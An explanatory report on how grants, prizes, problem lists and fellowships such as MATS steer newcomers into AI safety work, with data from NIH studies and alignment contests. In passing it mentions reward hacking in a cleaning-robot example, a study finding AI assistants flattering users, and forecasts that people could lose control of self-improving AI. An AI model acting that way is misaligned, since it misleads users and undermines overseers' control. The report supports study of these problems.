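After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, some of his former colleagues wrote to one another that he had only said in public what they had all been saying in private. According to The Irish Times, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used office chats, encrypted groups and private dinners to discuss how to raise awareness of the risks, and some urged their top executives to pause development. The article relies on about a dozen employees, who may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

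Several safety researchers spoke publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade above 10%, and Julie Steele of OpenAI called on AI companies to slow down. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold their companies to safety commitments. She asked employees who stayed to think about how they could use their leverage.

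A safety researcher who resigns can speak more freely but loses full access to the most capable models, so the field loses less research if people can speak out without leaving. It isn't clear how much researchers can achieve by staying and speaking out, because some of the executives they were trying to persuade already agreed that AI was dangerous but were worried about stock-market listings, Chinese competitors and whether an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law.

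### Whether newcomers should do research or politics

Luisa Rodriguez presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She used to answer cautiously when people asked whether they should move into AI safety. In autumn 2026 she urged listeners who thought they might be able to do the work to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, even if their current work was as valuable as saving children's lives.

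She recommends that people try to influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can produce useful results quickly. She takes this list from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of 80,000 Hours. By this standard, most newcomers who choose research should probably test models for dangerous behaviour, and few should work on long-term theory.

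Her argument depends on how much time is left. She thinks AI companies may soon hand over further development to their own models, and people could lose control within 12 to 18 months. If someone has a year and needs three months to change careers, nine useful months remain, and each month of delay uses up a ninth of them. On that timetable, the usual route into research through a course and a fellowship is much too slow.

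Rodriguez accepts that there may be more time than this. If there is, a rush towards work that can produce results in 2027 will leave even fewer people on the slower problems. She also admits that many people who plan to change careers give up once they see how much effort it takes.

Others favour politics without relying on such a short deadline. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would pass some kind of AI law regardless, and that its content would depend on which organised groups took part. He thinks people worried about extinction can't match the industry's money unless they join forces with people worried about jobs, children or data centres. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants to start with those concerns and then bring in the risk of extinction. Akshyae Singh, who helped found a programme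 for AI safety video makers, argues that the field is too narrow to speak for most of the people AI will affect.

Some established researchers share part of this criticism. About two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts answered a survey about the community's biggest mistakes. Their main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Seventeen people can't represent the field, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

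Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doesn't want a popular movement. He fears that it would take on so many causes that it would stop campaigning about extinction, and that the demands that attract supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, would make poor policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert reputation and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. He accepts that there is a huge gap between insiders and everyone else, and says he doesn't know how to close it.

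A campaigner can quickly become a problem for a research organisation. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread in which he said burning down the AI laboratories would be the proper reaction to the race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

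In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Supporters of a movement can answer that climate campaigners warned for decades of an existential danger without causing much violence of this kind, and that organised politics gives frightened people a better way to act on their fear.

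Both sides have a point. A law that requires developers to prove their models safe will achieve little if nobody knows how to do so. But a company under pressure to release its next model may ignore good research unless laws, customers or its own staff give it a reason not to.

For most newcomers, the shortage of mentors probably matters more than this argument. Many people turned away by fellowships could organise meetings, make videos or talk to their representatives without taking any of a mentor's time. A television producer who became a junior researcher would also stop using most of his professional skills, and a theorist with no gift for speaking would gain little by moving to Washington.

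The choice is much harder for experienced researchers who can also speak convincingly in public, as Hendrycks found in 2022. They are often the mentors newcomers most want, so when one spends a year on politics, the field may lose a year of training as well as research.

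## Steering with grants and prizes

A funder can try to influence which problems newcomers choose by paying for work on some problems and not others. This takes less of experienced researchers' time than supervision, and it can reach scientists who would never apply for a fellowship. But money only steers people who would otherwise have studied something else, and those who already work on a topic are usually the first to apply for money to study it.

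### When a grant is worth changing topic for

Suppose a researcher compares what she can expect to gain from a grant with what it would cost her to go after it. She applies if:

chance of winning × size of grant > switching cost + cost of applying

A researcher's switching cost is what she loses in time, reputation and output by moving to a different problem. If the grant is $200,000, her chance of winning is 10% and applying costs nothing, her expected winnings are $20,000. A researcher with a switching cost of $10,000 will apply, but one with a cost of $50,000 won't. The second researcher would apply if the grant were more than $500,000 at the same odds, or if her chance of winning the $200,000 grant were above 25%.

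A funder with a fixed budget can't get this result just by making its grants bigger. With $2 million and 100 applicants, it can award ten grants of $200,000, which gives each applicant a 10% chance, or four of $500,000, which gives each a 4% chance. The expected gain is $20,000 per applicant either way. To attract 100 people with switching costs of $50,000 each, the funder needs more than $5 million.

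The rule is crude. A grant pays for research, so a researcher may value it at much less than its face value. The rule also assumes that she bears the switching cost whether or not she wins, which is roughly true if she must spend months learning a subject before she can write a convincing proposal. If she can wait for the decision before changing anything, she risks only the effort of applying, and even the researcher with the $50,000 switching cost should try for the $200,000 grant. Prizes are riskier for researchers because they pay only after the work is done, and most entrants get nothing. A prize should therefore mainly attract people who can try the problem without much time or money.

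By the same reasoning, steering newcomers may take less money than steering established scientists. A professor's laboratory, students, unfinished papers and reputation may all depend on her current topic. A graduate with no settled topic has little of this to lose, so a small grant could decide what she works on. This is an inference from the rule, not a research finding, and it could fail in practice. A newcomer has no record to show, so her chance of winning may be only 2%. The chance of a $200,000 grant is then worth $4,000 to her, which is too little if changing her plans would cost $5,000. If one funder can steer her with a small grant, another funder or an AI company can probably do the same.

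Longer grants may not help newcomers much either. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) described hypothetical grants of random size and length to a representative sample of American academics and asked how each would change their research strategy. Only tenured professors were more willing to take risks with longer grants. Someone who will need a job when the grant ends apparently still wants safe results. This was a survey, and people may act differently with real money. But the findings make it less likely that funders could get newcomers to work on Wentworth's hard problems simply by supporting them for longer.

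### What a change of direction costs in biomedicine

The best estimate of switching costs comes from the actual choices of American biomedical researchers. NIH grant applicants commonly propose their own ideas, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The data covered 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, NIH grant applicants, and their earlier publications.

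The calls are a fair test of steering. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Congress also influences the topics, though usually not very precisely. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, legislators asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call about dangerous pathogens.

Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. Two texts score as similar if they often mention the same topics, with rare topics counting for more. Myers then looked at who applied to each call, taking into account the money on offer and the likely number of competitors. If scientists pass up a generous call because it is slightly outside their subject, the money they forgo gives an idea of how much it would take to persuade them to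 make the change.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that larger sums attracted more applicants, but that similarity between a call and a scientist's earlier work mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

An early draft of the study, as relayed by Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In an example from the published paper's appendix, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine on monkeys or, a little further from the original work, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. It would take about a fourfold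 increase in expected funding to offset the scientist's reluctance to choose the more distant of two such projects.

Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant. If the $4 million is an average over winning and losing, as the model implies, a scientist with a one-in-ten chance of winning would need a grant of $40 million.

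Myers notes that changes of 30% are common in the data, so scientists evidently make them without anyone offering $4 million. Curiosity, a new colleague or a surprising result may be enough. The estimate is better understood as what it costs to move scientists in a direction somebody else has chosen. It may also include more than the cost of switching, because scientists whose past work is far from the topic may expect reviewers to prefer a specialist.

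The figure shouldn't be applied to alignment. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas many alignment researchers need only a computer and access to a model. The NIH applicants also had careers to protect, which most newcomers to alignment don't. The more useful finding is that a targeted call first attracts the people whose work would have to change least.

Myers also checked whether the money changed what winners did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, about as long as many NIH grants last.

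Even so, the published paper finds that targeted calls may more than make up for their extra cost because more productive scientists apply. A funder could therefore get a lot of good research on its chosen topic without changing anyone's long-term interests.

Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always expect papers in return for a grant. An alignment funder could instead pay a cryptographer for a year of reading and small experiments, with no publication required. In terms of the rule, this would lower the switching cost rather than raise the reward, though some people would take the year and then go back to cryptography.

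### What happens to a topic after a prize

Prizes may influence many people besides the winners. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines and 405 prizes, which were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, including some before the prize.

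Prize committees tend to reward topics that are already doing well, so Jin and colleagues compared each prizewinning topic with five from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They used six yearly measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, and the numbers of continuing scientists, new entrants and stars (the most-cited 5% of people in the whole discipline). For each prizewinning topic, they first picked up to 40 topics with similar histories, then chose five of these so that the prizewinning and comparison groups as a whole showed no significant difference on any measure in the prize year or any of the ten years before it.

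They expressed the later gap as a difference between logarithms:

Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(average of its five comparison topics)

Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers than the comparison topics. They also had 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants, 47% more star scientists and 55% more continuing scientists. The gap opened in the year after the prize. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, which matters for steering because they had no established topic.

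The growth doesn't seem to have come from research grants. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, that funding stayed about the same after the prize, yet the topics grew faster than similar ones. Growth was larger after prizes for recent work and after prizes confined to one discipline, but a cash award was associated with only about 2% more growth in citations. People may have been responding to the recognition, or to whatever the committee saw in the work.

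Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes cause the growth, and their matching can't show that they do. A committee of experts may notice that a discovery is about to transform a topic before the effect shows up in ten years of counts, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize. They also linked topics to prizes loosely, with roughly four topics for each award, and the committee may have had only one of them in mind. Growth also varied a lot among prizewinning topics. Only 60% grew more than their comparison topics, and chance alone would give about half.

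If prizes do attract researchers, a respected annual award for recent work on a neglected alignment problem might be a cheap way to steer them. There is some room for one, since Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious of about 2,700 international science prizes and found that computer science has few of them for its size. A third of the 99 first appeared after 2000, so a new prize can become prominent. But researchers won't care about a prize until it is respected, and alignment prizes have had trouble gaining respect before.

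### Prizes for alignment research

The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and paid for good work on alignment in general. The first round drew over 40 entries. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the prize a success and raised the total for its six winners from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. Interest fell over the four rounds, for which LessWrong lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, with six, five, two and four winners. The organisers thought the prize lacked prestige and took too much of their time.

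In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a more specific contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem Alice works on in Wentworth's example. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a way of training a model to answer honestly. A proposal could win without solving the whole problem, as long as it survived every counterexample the center had already published, so that the judges would have to think of a new one to defeat it.

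The Alignment Research Center had 30 proposals from 25 people by 14 January, and it awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest it had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The contest got almost five times as many entries as the best round of the earlier prize. A surge didn't contribute to this, because the contest closed before that spring's alarm on LessWrong.

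Proposals earned about $1,400 on average, so an entrant who values her time at $50 an hour would break even if she spent 28 hours on one. One entrant reported needing about five hours to get to know the problem and one more to write a proposal. For someone that fast, the expected prize was worth the time. Others spent much longer. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results described losing a lot of time on ideas that led nowhere, but had learned some of the basics of machine learning along the way.

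The contest produced few new ideas. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that the judges hadn't seen, but most explored approaches the judges had already considered. Nobody won the $50,000 that the Alignment Research Center had reserved for a promising proposal it hadn't thought of, or one that required a new idea to defeat. About a year later, a LessWrong moderator couldn't name a winning proposal that was both new and very promising. The center continued to work on the problem itself, and its next major paper on it was about formalising the presumption of independence.

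But the center had said in advance that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The contest did better by that measure. For little more than the $200,000 grant in the example above, it drew 197 attempts at a problem that Wentworth later said researchers flinch away from. The totals don't show how many of the entrants were still working on alignment a year later. A $5,000 prize is a good reward for a week's work, but it doesn't pay for a career, and someone like Wentworth's Alice would still have needed a funder for the months that followed.

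The contest also depended on experts' time. The organisers answered questions, gave feedback on rough outlines and had to understand every serious proposal well enough to find a case where it failed. If a surge had multiplied the entries by ten, they could hardly have kept this up.

### Calls for proposals and for founders

A grant can support someone for much longer than prizes like these can. In December 2023, at the end of that year's surge, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. It offered university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers $100,000 to $2 million each, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it as a stipend. Applicants didn't need any experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised quick decisions. This was a sensible design for newcomers, because applying took little effort and a student could live on the money.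 But applications closed in February 2024, and in May OpenAI disbanded the team behind the grants. A student who had changed topic for a one-year fellowship could no longer count on that team to support a second year.

The British government's Alignment Project had £27 million, so its first 60 grants averaged at most £450,000, enough to employ several people for a year or two. The project invited researchers from fields such as cryptography and economics, who would have to move far from their earlier work. According to Hill and colleagues' research on pivots, they would on average produce fewer highly cited papers at first. The number of funded projects doesn't show how many recipients made that move.

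In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aimed a technical call for proposals at people who already knew machine learning. *A Call for AI Safety Research* opened with the argument that AI systems might soon reach human level and pursue goals nobody had given them. The funder expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas, and the first stage of an application took only 300 words. With so many areas, a machine-learning researcher had a good chance of finding one close to her current work. That makes a call attractive, but it also means many applicants don't have to change their work much.

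In September 2026, in the middle of the surge, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes talented people as the bottleneck and promises talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and in exceptional cases $200 million or more. Coefficient publishes a list of ideas but also accepts others that directly address catastrophic risks from AI.

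Tailwind changes nearly every term of the rule. The sums are large, a strong candidate may need only a short pitch meeting, and competitive salaries reduce what a founder gives up. Those salaries may not be enough for staff at leading AI companies, a group Coefficient particularly wants, because they could lose shares worth far more than a salary. Most newcomers couldn't apply, because Coefficient is looking for people with strong technical ability or experience of building companies, systems or research programmes. Tailwind could still affect newcomers indirectly, because each new organisation will hire people to work on whatever its founder has chosen. It could also lead some of the field's few mentors to become managers.

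The quickest example of steering in 2026 was a direct grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. The funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten.

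This approach has some advantages over an open call. A mathematician with a job offer doesn't have to count on winning a grant, and a famous colleague makes the move more respectable. Mathematicians may also lose less by switching fields than they used to, if AI is making their old topics less rewarding. Astral Codex Ten recommended the institute to mathematicians who were depressed about recent AI results in their subject and wondered what was left for them to do. The mathematicians have only just begun, so it is too early to tell whether they will make progress on alignment.

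### Telling new work from old work with a new label

A researcher whose work already almost fits a call for proposals has every reason to apply, since she may only need to rewrite her introduction. For example, someone who studies how image classifiers cope with noisy data can call the work AI safety, and under a broad enough definition she is right. If the funder then counts her papers as a result of the call, it is counting the same line of research under a new label.

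Some designs make it harder to pass off old work as new. The ELK contest set one problem with a published list of counterexamples, so an old paper with a new title would have failed unless it dealt with them. The Alignment Research Center did pay for some old work, but it did so openly, giving four people retroactive prizes worth $11,000 in total for proposals they had made before the contest. One recipient suggested giving a quarter of his prize to another researcher, whose earlier comment he thought had doubled his chance of having the idea. A call that covers 21 areas can't be so strict, and its reviewers have to judge from a short proposal whether the applicant plans anything new.

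If a good alignment researcher is short of money or computing power, a grant for her existing work lets her do more, as it did for the NIH's winners. Much of Coefficient's recent money has gone to established groups for this reason, including more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years. Such grants increase the field's output without changing which problems people study.

To find out whether a call has steered anyone, a funder could adapt Myers's method and follow the applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people win grants of $300,000 and 60 equally good applicants don't. In each group, 20 had already published on alignment. Two years after the grants end, 45 of the winners and 30 of the others are publishing on it. The call then added 15 alignment researchers for its $18 million, or $1.2 million each, as well as whatever extra work it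 bought from the other winners. Dividing the total by all 45 gives $400,000 each, but that includes the 20 who had already published on alignment and ten more who, judging by the other group, would have come anyway.

In alignment, the comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because someone who just misses one grant may get money from another funder for the same project. It would still be far more informative than a list of winners. Reading everyone's papers would take a lot of staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its work. But software can compare the text of each applicant's papers from before and after the call, as Myers did for thousands of biomedical papers, so staff would only need to check the doubtful cases.

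## Steering with training, mentors and lists of problems

A grant pays a newcomer to choose a problem, but a list of open problems can show her how to start on it. One expert can write such a list in a few weeks, and any number of people can read it without taking up a mentor's time.

### Lists of problems

The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that restated worries about AI as questions for experiments. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The paper illustrates five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a harmful side effect). If its developers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up (reward hacking). It can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from occasional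 answers (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

The paper also suggested experiments. For example, a graduate student could start studying side effects within a week by giving a simulated agent a simple task such as moving a block, filling the room with vases, and seeing whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to.

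Researchers took up these problems. In 2017 a team at DeepMind published a set of small simulated environments that covered four of the five, and in 2019 OpenAI released a larger set for safe exploration. Alex Turner, who sent the Senate committee a statement in 2026, worked on side effects as a doctoral student. But DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety researchers, and Amodei helped write the paper presenting OpenAI's set. He and Christiano also co-wrote one of the most influential early papers on training AI systems from human judgements. The list's authors therefore did some of the work that seems to show its influence, and they would probably have done it anyway.

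The later literature doesn't look much like the list. Of the main topics in *Whose Safety?*, only oversight closely matches one of the five problems, and it accounts for few of the papers. Interpretability, the most common topic, was not on the list. The 2016 paper was mostly about agents that learn by trial and error, and researchers moved to language models a few years later. Still, reward hacking, which was on the list, reappeared in a new form in the break-in at Hugging Face.

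Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote a list aimed much more directly at beginners. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* began appearing on LessWrong in late December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a network computes. Nanda sorted the problems by subject, rated their difficulty, and explained how to start. He had also written TransformerLens, a free software package for looking inside language models.

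Interpretability papers have multiplied since 2020, but more slowly than safety papers as a whole, so their growth is no evidence that the list worked. The list may still have had an effect, since interpretability might have grown even more slowly without it.

Individual careers don't show how much Nanda's list contributed either. Joseph Bloom maintained TransformerLens for a time, had Nanda as his mentor at MATS, and now leads model transparency research at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Nanda's list, software and supervision all drew people towards the same subject, so their effects are hard to separate.

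Citations are a poor measure of uptake, because many authors cite a famous list of problems in their introduction and then do what they already planned. A better test would compare listed problems with similar ones that the expert left out, much as Jin and colleagues compared prizewinning topics with others. The comparison would still be unfair if the expert had listed the most promising problems.

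A randomized experiment could measure how much work a list of problems attracts. Suppose that an expert writes 400 problems, publishes a random half and holds back the rest for two years. If researchers then publish on 50 of the listed problems and 35 of the others, the list has drawn work to about 15 more problems. Nobody seems to have tried this. Holding back good problems may delay work on them, but an expert who can't publish 400 at once, or who fears that nobody would read so many, loses little by picking the first 200 at random.

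### What interests machine-learning researchers

A list of problems helps only people who already want to work on the subject. To learn what might interest other machine-learning researchers, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts and talks to 28 people who had published at leading conferences, and asked how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 2022).

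The researchers tended to prefer technical material by people in their own field. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, another author of *Concrete Problems*, on how larger models can behave in qualitatively new ways. Their least favourite was a philosopher's argument that advanced AI systems might seek power. This fits what happened after 2014, when most machine-learning researchers ignored Bostrom's book but some took up the 2016 paper.

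The study was a small pilot, and the favourite texts may have been better written or easier to read. Liking a text also doesn't mean a researcher will change her research topic. She might enjoy Steinhardt's posts because they are less demanding than the claim that her work could help to kill everyone.

Gates also discussed the arguments with 97 AI researchers in interviews in 2022. According to *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023), about half of those who answered a survey some months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it led them to do something new at work. That is a large effect for one conversation, but the survey may overstate it. Respondents were answering the people who had run the interviews, and "something new" could mean reading a few papers. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had no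 interview, and many people in the field became more interested in alignment that year.

Even so, the gap between the two answers is useful. More than three times as many people said they had changed their minds as said they had changed what they did. Some of those who changed only their minds may have needed a supervisor or a salary, which a better argument can't provide.

### How MATS matches fellows with mentors

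A fellowship can supply both for a few months. At MATS, fellows work in streams, each led by a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared subject. In summer 2026, applicants first marked the broad tracks that interested them. Those who reached the last stage then applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked its applicants.

MATS decides which mentors to accept, and so which subjects it offers, though it can't make anyone study theory under this system. At 1.2 fellows per mentor, replacing ten experimental mentors with ten theorists would move about 12 places in each cohort from experiments to theory, a lot for a subject with only a handful of conference papers a year.

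The table uses figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* to show how many people marked each track and how many of them received an offer. Many people marked more than one track, so the columns add up to more than the 2,203 applicants and 126 offers.

| Track | Applicants who marked it | Share of all applicants | Offers | Share of all offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% |
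| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% |

Nearly a third of applicants were at least interested in theory. That share is surprisingly high if many newcomers avoid hard problems from the start, as Wentworth thinks they do. But marking a box takes no effort, and the theory track may include some fairly easy projects.

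Theory may also have had more good candidates than places. Of the applicants interested in theory who reached the last stage, a third got onto at least one stream's ranked list, compared with 23% of those interested in empirical work. But only 36 of the 75 on those lists received an offer, compared with 107 of 147 for empirical work. Some of the 39 without an offer may have been on an empirical stream's list. If most were on theory streams' lists, MATS could have filled several more theory streams with people mentors already wanted. MATS writes that theory and infrastructure applicants did better than empirical ones at most stages, but its figures don't support this.

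The scoring for the empirical track, on the other hand, makes it harder for people to change subject. Language models scored each applicant, and MATS combined the scores like this:

score = 0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The multiplier *m* depends on how close the applicant's experience is to the streams she applied for. It is 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for more distant experience. If two applicants each score 80 on all three parts before the multiplier, the one with direct experience gets 80 overall and the one from a distant field gets 64. Mathematics makes up a fifth of the technical score, and so only 7% of the total.

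This is reasonable if the aim is to get good research out of 12 weeks. It also means applicants get in most easily by choosing a stream close to their previous work, as Myers found with the NIH's targeted calls. A physicist who wanted to start experimenting on language models would have to be much better than her competitors at everything else.

Fellows usually settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, and some mentors direct the work much more closely than others (MATS, 2026). The theorist Abram Demski, for example, discusses his current research with his fellows and tries to agree a topic by the second week, according to MATS. This early choice can have lasting effects, because fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get an extension and may not receive it if they drop the mentor's subject halfway through.

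A mentor can also steer a newcomer towards a problem that companies won't solve just by making models more capable, such as sycophancy. MATS features *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS fellow Meg Tong co-wrote. Tong and her colleagues found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. One reason was that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training on human judgements could reward flattery.

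Other fellows ended up in work very different from their mentors'. Thomas Larsen had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of decisions under deep uncertainty, "because I liked math". MATS placed him first with Wentworth and then with Soares, who both thought the field neglected its hardest problems. He worked at MIRI for a while and then founded an organisation that lobbied for AI safety laws. Larsen says MATS helped him see which parts of the problem mattered. If he is right, the programme did steer him, though eventually out of technical research.

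MATS (2026) also announced two new tracks outside alignment research for its autumn 2026 cohort, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations. These need not reduce the number of places for alignment research, since MATS was moving from two cohorts a year to three. The separate MATS residency has a track for people who want to build a new research agenda rather than join a mentor's existing work, according to *Applications for the 2027 Winter intake*. That could suit a newcomer of the kind Wentworth hopes for, but the residency has very few places.

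### What the alumni figures can't show

MATS's most quoted result is that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. The 2025 cutoff is sometimes left out, as in January 2026, when MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni did so. By September, MATS gave a figure of 75% for alumni in general. The lower figure may only reflect how many had recently finished and were still looking for a job. If these figures come from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, they may be too high because people who had left the field were less likely to reply.

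Even a perfect count of the fellows who entered the field wouldn't show how many did so because of MATS. According to MATS, the ideal applicant is strongly motivated to make a career of AI safety, has research experience at roughly postgraduate level, and knows as much about the field as a BlueDot course would teach. Many such people would have entered the field anyway. The 80% figure would mean that MATS added 20 people per 100 fellows if 60 would have entered anyway, but only five if 75 would have.

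Competition for jobs can reduce the effect further. If a research group has one vacancy and hires a MATS fellow instead of someone else, the number of alignment researchers stays the same, though the group may benefit from hiring a better researcher. Fellows who start new organisations can increase the number because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know each other's work there.

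Hobbhahn is in a good position to judge, but MATS chose the testimonials on its website, and nobody can observe the career he would have had without the program. Larsen's estimate that MATS helped him learn at more than three times his previous rate has the same weaknesses. Larsen also says he would otherwise have been studying alignment theory on his own, so he was already in the field.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

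Short of choosing fellows at random, the best way to estimate a fellowship's effect, as with a grant, is to compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for NIH fellowships in biomedicine, using review scores to identify applicants near the cut-off. The fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of around 20%.

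MATS has a line of this kind, because a computed score decided most of the applicants who reached the last stage. Crossing it didn't guarantee a place, so an estimate has to allow for that:

effect of a place = (share in the field, just above the line − share just below) / (share with places, just above − share just below)

Suppose that 10% of the people just above the line and none of those just below it got a place, and that two years later 33% of the first group and 30% of the second work on alignment. The effect of a place is then the 3-point difference divided by 10%, or 30 percentage points.

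In practice this line is nearly useless. Only 16% of those who reached the last stage received an offer. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* notes that a higher score predicted a better chance with mentors, so the share was probably lower for people who barely got there. If 5% of them got a place and a place added 30 points, the groups on either side of the line would differ by 1.5 points. A study would need about 15,000 people on each side to detect that reliably. The seven MATS cohorts with published figures since 2023 attracted fewer than 8,000 applications in total.

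A more useful study would compare the last applicants to receive offers in each stream with those next on its waiting list. In summer 2026, 63 applicants got onto a mentor's list without receiving an offer. With 63 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 25 points. With five cohorts of that size, it could detect a difference of about 11 points. MATS could easily improve the test by asking mentors to mark applicants they consider equally good and choosing among them at random.

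No such comparison appears to have been published for MATS or any other alignment fellowship. MATS's 2026 analysis mainly examines whether its selection process picks the right people. One part, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, comes close because it looks at people who advanced without reaching the required score. But it compares them with others who also advanced, so it can help MATS choose fellows and can't show what the fellowship does for them.

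To measure steering, a study would also have to record what people work on, since a fellow and an unsuccessful applicant could both end up in alignment but on different problems. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that selectors scored how each applicant prioritised the risks of AI. MATS could use those scores as a baseline and reassess the same people a year later, including those from the waiting list. If only the fellows had moved towards their mentors' priorities, that would be good evidence that mentors change minds, whereas if both groups had moved the same way, the news would be the more likely cause.

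### Fellowships inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships, where the company chooses both the fellows and the subjects. Anthropic's programme, announced in late 2024, pays outsiders to spend several months on a project with the company's researchers, in areas such as oversight, interpretability and the control of models that may be untrustworthy. OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 with broader priorities, including evaluations, robustness, severe misuse, the oversight of AI agents, ethics and privacy. A fellow at Anthropic is therefore more likely to work on alignment in the narrow sense.

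Companies can probably steer newcomers more strongly than MATS can, because they can offer them jobs. Anthropic has said that between a quarter and a half of the fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Someone who hopes for such an offer has good reason to choose a problem the company cares about and avoid one that would embarrass it. Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on harm from systems in everyday use, and a fellowship with the same incentives would probably not produce many more.

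A company can also change its priorities quickly, as OpenAI did when it disbanded its alignment team in 2024. And the people it trains may go on to make models more capable, as Jacob Coxon did after his OpenAI residency.

Company and independent fellowships differ less than they appear to, since many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls on the MATS website that his mentor got the group access to more models and a large computing budget. Independent theorists can rarely offer that, so the companies' topics have an advantage when MATS lets applicants choose their streams, even though it treats all its mentors alike.

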